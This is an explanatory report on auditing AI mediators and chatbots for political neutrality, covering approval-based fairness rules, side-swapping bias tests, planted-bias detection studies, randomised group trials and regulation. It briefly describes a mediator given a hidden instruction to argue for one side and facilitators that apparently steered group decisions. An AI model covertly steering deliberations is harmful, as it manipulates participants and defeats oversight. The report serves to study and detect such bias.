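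Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, argue that the two kinds of question are hard to separate because people's values affect which sources they trust. That is often true, and the opponents in this example might distrust a count that the council paid for. But the mediator could then explain how the council counted the shoppers and why some people doubt the result, without having to take a position halfway between the two sides.

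### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes a standard he calls maximum equal approval as an alternative to having no effect. Stray and colleagues define it in two steps. They first discard any answer if another gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. From the remaining answers, which economists call the Pareto frontier, they pick the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

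| | Side A | Side B | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 90% | 40% | 65% | 50 points |
| Answer 2 | 62% | 60% | 61% | 2 points |
| Answer 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Both sides approve of answer 3 equally, but both prefer answer 2, so the rule discards answer 3. Answer 2 then beats answer 1 because the gap in approval between the sides is much smaller. A rule that maximised average approval would choose answer 1, even though most of side B rejects it. Unlike the election inside the Habermas Machine, the rule also compares sides rather than counting individuals, so a large side can't outvote a small one.

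However, the rule can give up a lot of approval on one side for a small gain on the other. If a fourth answer had the approval of 80% of side A and 59% of side B, the rule would still choose answer 2, which has 18 points less approval from side A and only one point more from side B. Stray and colleagues expect that small changes in wording would usually produce an answer better than either, but an organiser with only a few drafts might reasonably prefer the fourth answer.

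In a test of this idea, 7,434 Americans rated AI responses to questions on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. The 200 questions came from Reddit posts and ranged from neutral to angry. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote a response for each side and a balanced one, with a short paragraph from each perspective. Each participant rated four responses without knowing which model had written them. The approval scores below run from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree" with the statement "I approve of this AI response".

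| Response | Liberal side | Conservative side | Issues on which it won under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.69 | 0.68 | 60% |
| GPT, usual | 0.72 | 0.60 | 15% |
| Gemini, usual | 0.69 | 0.62 | 15% |
| Claude, usual | 0.70 | 0.64 | 10% |
| Llama, usual | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0% |
| Grok, usual | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0% |
| GPT, for the liberal side | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0% |
| GPT, for the conservative side | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0% |

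Grok is a real example of answer 3. The two sides approved of its responses about equally, but on 95% of issues another response had higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. Grok was also balanced only overall, since it leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation.

On average, approval was less than 10% lower for the balanced response than for one that took the participant's own side, a surprisingly small drop. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% among conservatives on abortion. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who object to seeing the other side's case at all. One participant wrote that the case for school vouchers was simply wrong and that there was no second side to consider.

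This is encouraging for AI mediators, but people were rating answers to a stranger's question. They might be less generous toward a summary of their own words that was about to influence a decision. Only GPT wrote balanced responses, so the results show that the format works but don't establish that GPT is the fairest model.

### Who counts as a side?

To measure equal approval, researchers first have to divide people into sides. Dividing them by party would often be a mistake. In the ratings study, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main divide between liberals and conservatives. Stray and colleagues instead sorted people by their answer to one standard survey question on each issue, such as whether abortion should be legal. This method works less well when a dispute has three or four positions, or when people disagree about what the question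 is.

One proposal is to represent a position if enough people hold it, however weak the arguments for it. If an organiser wants at most four sides among 1,000 people, any group of 250 who largely agree with one another would be entitled to representation. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* uses a different cut-off for US politics, counting a question as a live debate only if at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

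Without some cut-off for when to present several viewpoints, a mediator may make a question seem controversial when it isn't. Fisher and colleagues turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions that they thought deserved a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 69% of the time, while GPT-4o usually answered directly.

The cut-off matters because the rule gives every recognised side the same weight. If 950 people support a plan and 50 oppose it, each opponent's approval counts 19 times as much as each supporter's. Stray and colleagues see this as protection for minorities, who often have less power. But it also gives a small, well-organised group a reason to claim to be a separate side.

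### When both sides approve of something false

An answer can win equal approval from both sides and still be wrong, most obviously when they share the same mistake. Stray and colleagues limited their study to policy questions that depend on values, although Stray had planned in *Politically Neutral AI* (2025) to include purely factual questions too. They still expect the equal-approval rule to favour accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side.

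I doubt this would be enough. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, listeners were very bad at noticing false claims. Asking people directly about accuracy may not help either, because people who dislike a text seem to rate it lower on every question. Stray and colleagues asked about approval, bias, fairness and whether the response included the participant's view, and the answers were strongly correlated. They cite research on news that found the same for ratings of accuracy and honesty.

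An organiser could avoid this problem by having experts check the factual claims in each draft, then using equal approval to choose among the drafts that pass. The winning text might be less popular with the side that has its facts wrong, but that is better than falsely telling the town that half its shoppers come by car.

### Swapping the sides

The easiest way to check for equal treatment is to give the mediator the same input with the sides reversed. An auditor could submit three opinions in favour of closing the high street and two against, then two in favour and three against. If the minority gets a third of the text when it favours closure but only a sentence when it opposes it, the mediator is not treating the sides equally. Opposing arguments rarely match exactly, so it is often more reliable to keep the opinions the same and swap only a label, such as the writer's party. Changing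 the order of the opinions would show whether the mediator favours whichever comes first.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a large test of this kind. It used 1,350 pairs of requests that took opposing political positions on the same topic, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each pair of responses was equally helpful and detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the newer Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%.

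The grader was one of Anthropic's models, but that probably didn't decide the result, since GPT-5's verdicts matched its verdicts on 92% of the pairs. Human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. Still, graders can be consistent and make the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

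Swapping the sides misses any fault that doesn't depend on which side is which. A mediator that always pulled groups toward the status quo, or toward vague compromises, could pass the test. The test also penalises a mediator for treating a true claim and a false one differently. Anthropic's version tested only single responses, mostly about US politics, whereas a mediator hears from both sides and may work with them over several rounds.

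### Different tests, different verdicts

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of the content of a model's answers. The test uses questions on 100 topics, each worded in five ways, from angry liberal to angry conservative. A version of GPT-5 then marks each answer down for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Angry questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and angry liberal questions produced the most.

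OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use showed any political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so bias could be much more common among political responses. If one response in 1,000 were political, up to 10% of the political ones could be biased. This matters for a deliberation platform, where nearly all responses would be political.

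Small changes to a test can also change its result. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated a Washington Post test that had told the model to answer in no more than 30 words. Without that limit, the share of answers giving only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%. Without any of the test's standing instructions, it fell to 34%. If a word limit leaves room for only one argument, the answer can't include the other side. An auditor should therefore test a mediator with the exact instructions and word limits that will apply when people use it.

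An independent audit's findings differed in some respects from the developers'. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write about 148,000 texts on 107 issues and compared the texts with the parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that none of the models clearly favoured one party. GPT mostly wrote neutral texts, but Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender.

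Grok did well on Anthropic's test but badly on the Swedish one, while GPT did well on the Swedish test but had the largest liberal lean in the study of approval. This may be partly because the researchers used different versions of the models, but the tests also measured different things. For example, a model that will argue either side on request passes a swap test even if the texts it writes unprompted lean one way. A single "neutrality score" would hide these differences.

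### Planting a bias to see whether anyone notices

Another approach is to show people transcripts and ask whether the AI favoured one side. If they say no, the AI may have been fair, or they may be bad at spotting bias, so the developers of Sway planted bias in some transcripts. Heterodox Academy reports that more than 600 Americans with varied politics saw no lean toward either side in real Sway conversations but did detect the planted bias.

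This makes the result much more convincing than a simple survey would be, but it rules out only biases at least as obvious as the planted ones, and the fact sheet doesn't give the strength of those. A better audit would plant biases of several strengths and report the weakest one that people reliably noticed. Even then, raters can't notice that a fact is missing if they have never heard it. In the charity experiment, a facilitator may also have steered groups by repeating a participant's proposal, which would look like good practice in a transcript.

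Sway's developers also surveyed more than 3,500 students, and 87% agreed that its AI facilitator, Guide, treated both sides with equal respect, while only 3% disagreed. But most students on one side might not have agreed, if that side was a small share of the sample. For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 students were liberal and 100 were conservative. If 93% of the liberals agreed but only 33% of the conservatives did, the overall figure would still be 87%. An organiser should therefore report each side's answers separately.

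### Letting participants correct the mediator

A mediator like the Habermas Machine predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and its predictions may be less accurate for some people than for others. Tessler and colleagues warn that this could happen to people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions during the deliberation, and having the system ask people questions when its predictions about their views are uncertain.

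An auditor could also use the corrections. If opponents of closure had to correct 30% of their predicted rankings and supporters only 10%, the mediator would be misrepresenting opponents more often. But this depends on participants checking the predictions, and few users of HABERMOLT ever revised the opinions their agents wrote for them. Participants could also report false preferences to pull the result their way. And correct predictions don't help if every draft favors the same side, because participants can only rank what the mediator has written.

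### Publishing the instructions and the logs

A hidden instruction to argue for one side, like the one in the basic income experiment, would be obvious to anyone who could read it. Organisers could therefore publish the mediator's instructions, the exact version of the model, and the conversations with names removed. Outsiders could then rerun old cases, as researchers have done to test X's decisions using the published code and data of Community Notes. Fisher and colleagues also propose a "political nutrition label", which would list a model's known leanings on several dimensions and their possible sources.

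Published instructions don't reveal biases that a model acquired in training. The charity facilitators had no instructions to favour any cause, yet some groups' allocations changed. Outsiders also need to confirm that the published version is the one people used, since a company can change a model without telling anyone. Logs help, but people may write less frankly if they know strangers will read their words.

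### Randomising groups between mediators

None of these checks measures whether a mediator changes what groups decide. To find out, an auditor can randomly assign groups to different mediators, or to a mediator and no mediator, and compare the decisions. The unit has to be the group, because people who have talked to each other don't give independent answers. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, the number of groups needed in each arm is

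groups per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / shift²

where SD is the spread of decisions between groups. Suppose groups are dividing a budget, and the share they give to one cause has an SD of 20 percentage points.

| Shift to detect | Groups per arm | People in total, in groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 points (the largest in the charity experiment) | about 207 | about 1,240 |
| 1 point | about 6,300 | about 38,000 |

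Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many groups, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift. A small audit that finds nothing is weak evidence of neutrality. An audit with 75 groups per arm would miss a real 5.5-point shift about six times in ten.

An auditor can reduce the number of groups needed by asking people for their preferred split before the discussion and adjusting for it. If groups' initial averages have a correlation of 0.7 with their final decisions, this roughly halves the number. Parisi and colleagues had every group work under several conditions and planned their sample around the differences within groups. With two mediators, this design would need at most 207 groups in total to detect a 5.5-point shift, instead of 207 per arm, unless a group's two decisions were negatively correlated. However, a group's experience with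 one mediator may affect how it works with the next.

Testing many outcomes further increases the number of groups an audit needs. With a standard correction for the charity experiment's 18 comparisons, the requirement would rise from 207 groups per arm to nearly 390. An auditor can avoid much of this increase by naming the few most important outcomes in advance.

A difference between arms also doesn't show which mediator is biased. Two mediators built on the same model could share a bias, and the audit would then find no difference. Groups without a mediator are a useful comparison but not a neutral one, because the most confident speaker may dominate them. If a mediator gives quieter people more influence, it should change some decisions. The auditor would then have to read the logs to see whether groups decided differently because of better arguments or because of something like a miscounted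 vote. A benchmark such as DeliberationBench could add evidence on whether the shift resembles the effect of a fair discussion.

### Why a one-point bias matters

Nobody in a single group would notice a 1-percentage-point bias, which would move $100 of a $10,000 budget. But if 10,000 such groups used the same mediator, the bias would move $1 million of their $100 million, always in the same direction.

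Human mediators may each be more biased than an AI and still do less harm overall. Suppose each of the 10,000 groups had a different human mediator, with biases that were typically about 5 points in random directions. These would mostly cancel out, leaving an average bias of around 0.05 points, or $50,000. Real mediators probably share some biases because they have similar training and backgrounds, so their biases would cancel less completely. Even so, a city that replaces many mediators with one AI system should hold the AI to a stricter standard than any one person.

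Scale also makes the bias easier to find. A platform that divided 10,000 groups between two mediators could detect a shift of about 1.1 points. An outside researcher would struggle to recruit that many people, so auditing for small biases depends on the platform operator's cooperation.

### What the law requires

The main US rule is an executive order from July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and request documentation from vendors.

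Stray complained in his research proposal that the White House had not defined neutrality. Its order does list ideas it treats as ideological bias. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* points out that these include unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are themselves politically disputed. The order also has little practical bearing on AI mediators. It covers federal purchases, so a city council could ignore it, and because it focuses on intent, it would probably allow accidental steering of the kind that seems to have occurred in the charity experiment.

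The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A mediator secretly instructed to mislead voters might meet all these conditions, but one that accidentally moved 5.5% of a charity budget almost certainly would not.

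Stricter rules that punished companies for unequal treatment by their AI mediators might encourage them to build mediators that say nothing of substance. From 1949, the US Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, and *AI's Political Architecture* notes a widespread belief that many stations responded by avoiding controversy. Requiring operators to allow audits and publish the results would carry less risk of encouraging evasive mediators.

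### Who should run the audits?

Developers should test their own models, since they can do it before release and fix what they find. But they choose the test, and they have reasons to please whoever is in power. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic publicised its neutrality work as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Publishing the questions and grading instructions, as Anthropic did, lets others rerun the test or design a harder one. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle political conversations and free expression.

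Governments are often a party to the dispute, so they aren't obviously better placed to check the mediator's neutrality. A council that has already drawn up plans to close the high street shouldn't be the only judge of whether the mediator was fair to the plans' opponents. University researchers are more independent. The Swedish study shows that they can test a model's writing without the developer's help, but they can't randomise groups on somebody else's platform.

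It would probably be best to split the work. The organiser would pay for the audit. Both sides would have to accept the auditor and agree, before the deliberation, on how to define the sides, which factual claims to check and how large a shift they would tolerate. A contract would require the mediator's operator to randomise groups and hand over the logs, and the auditor would publish the results whatever they were. A town with a single dispute and a few dozen groups could not detect a small bias by itself, so it would need to pool its results with those from other places that had used the same model and instructions.
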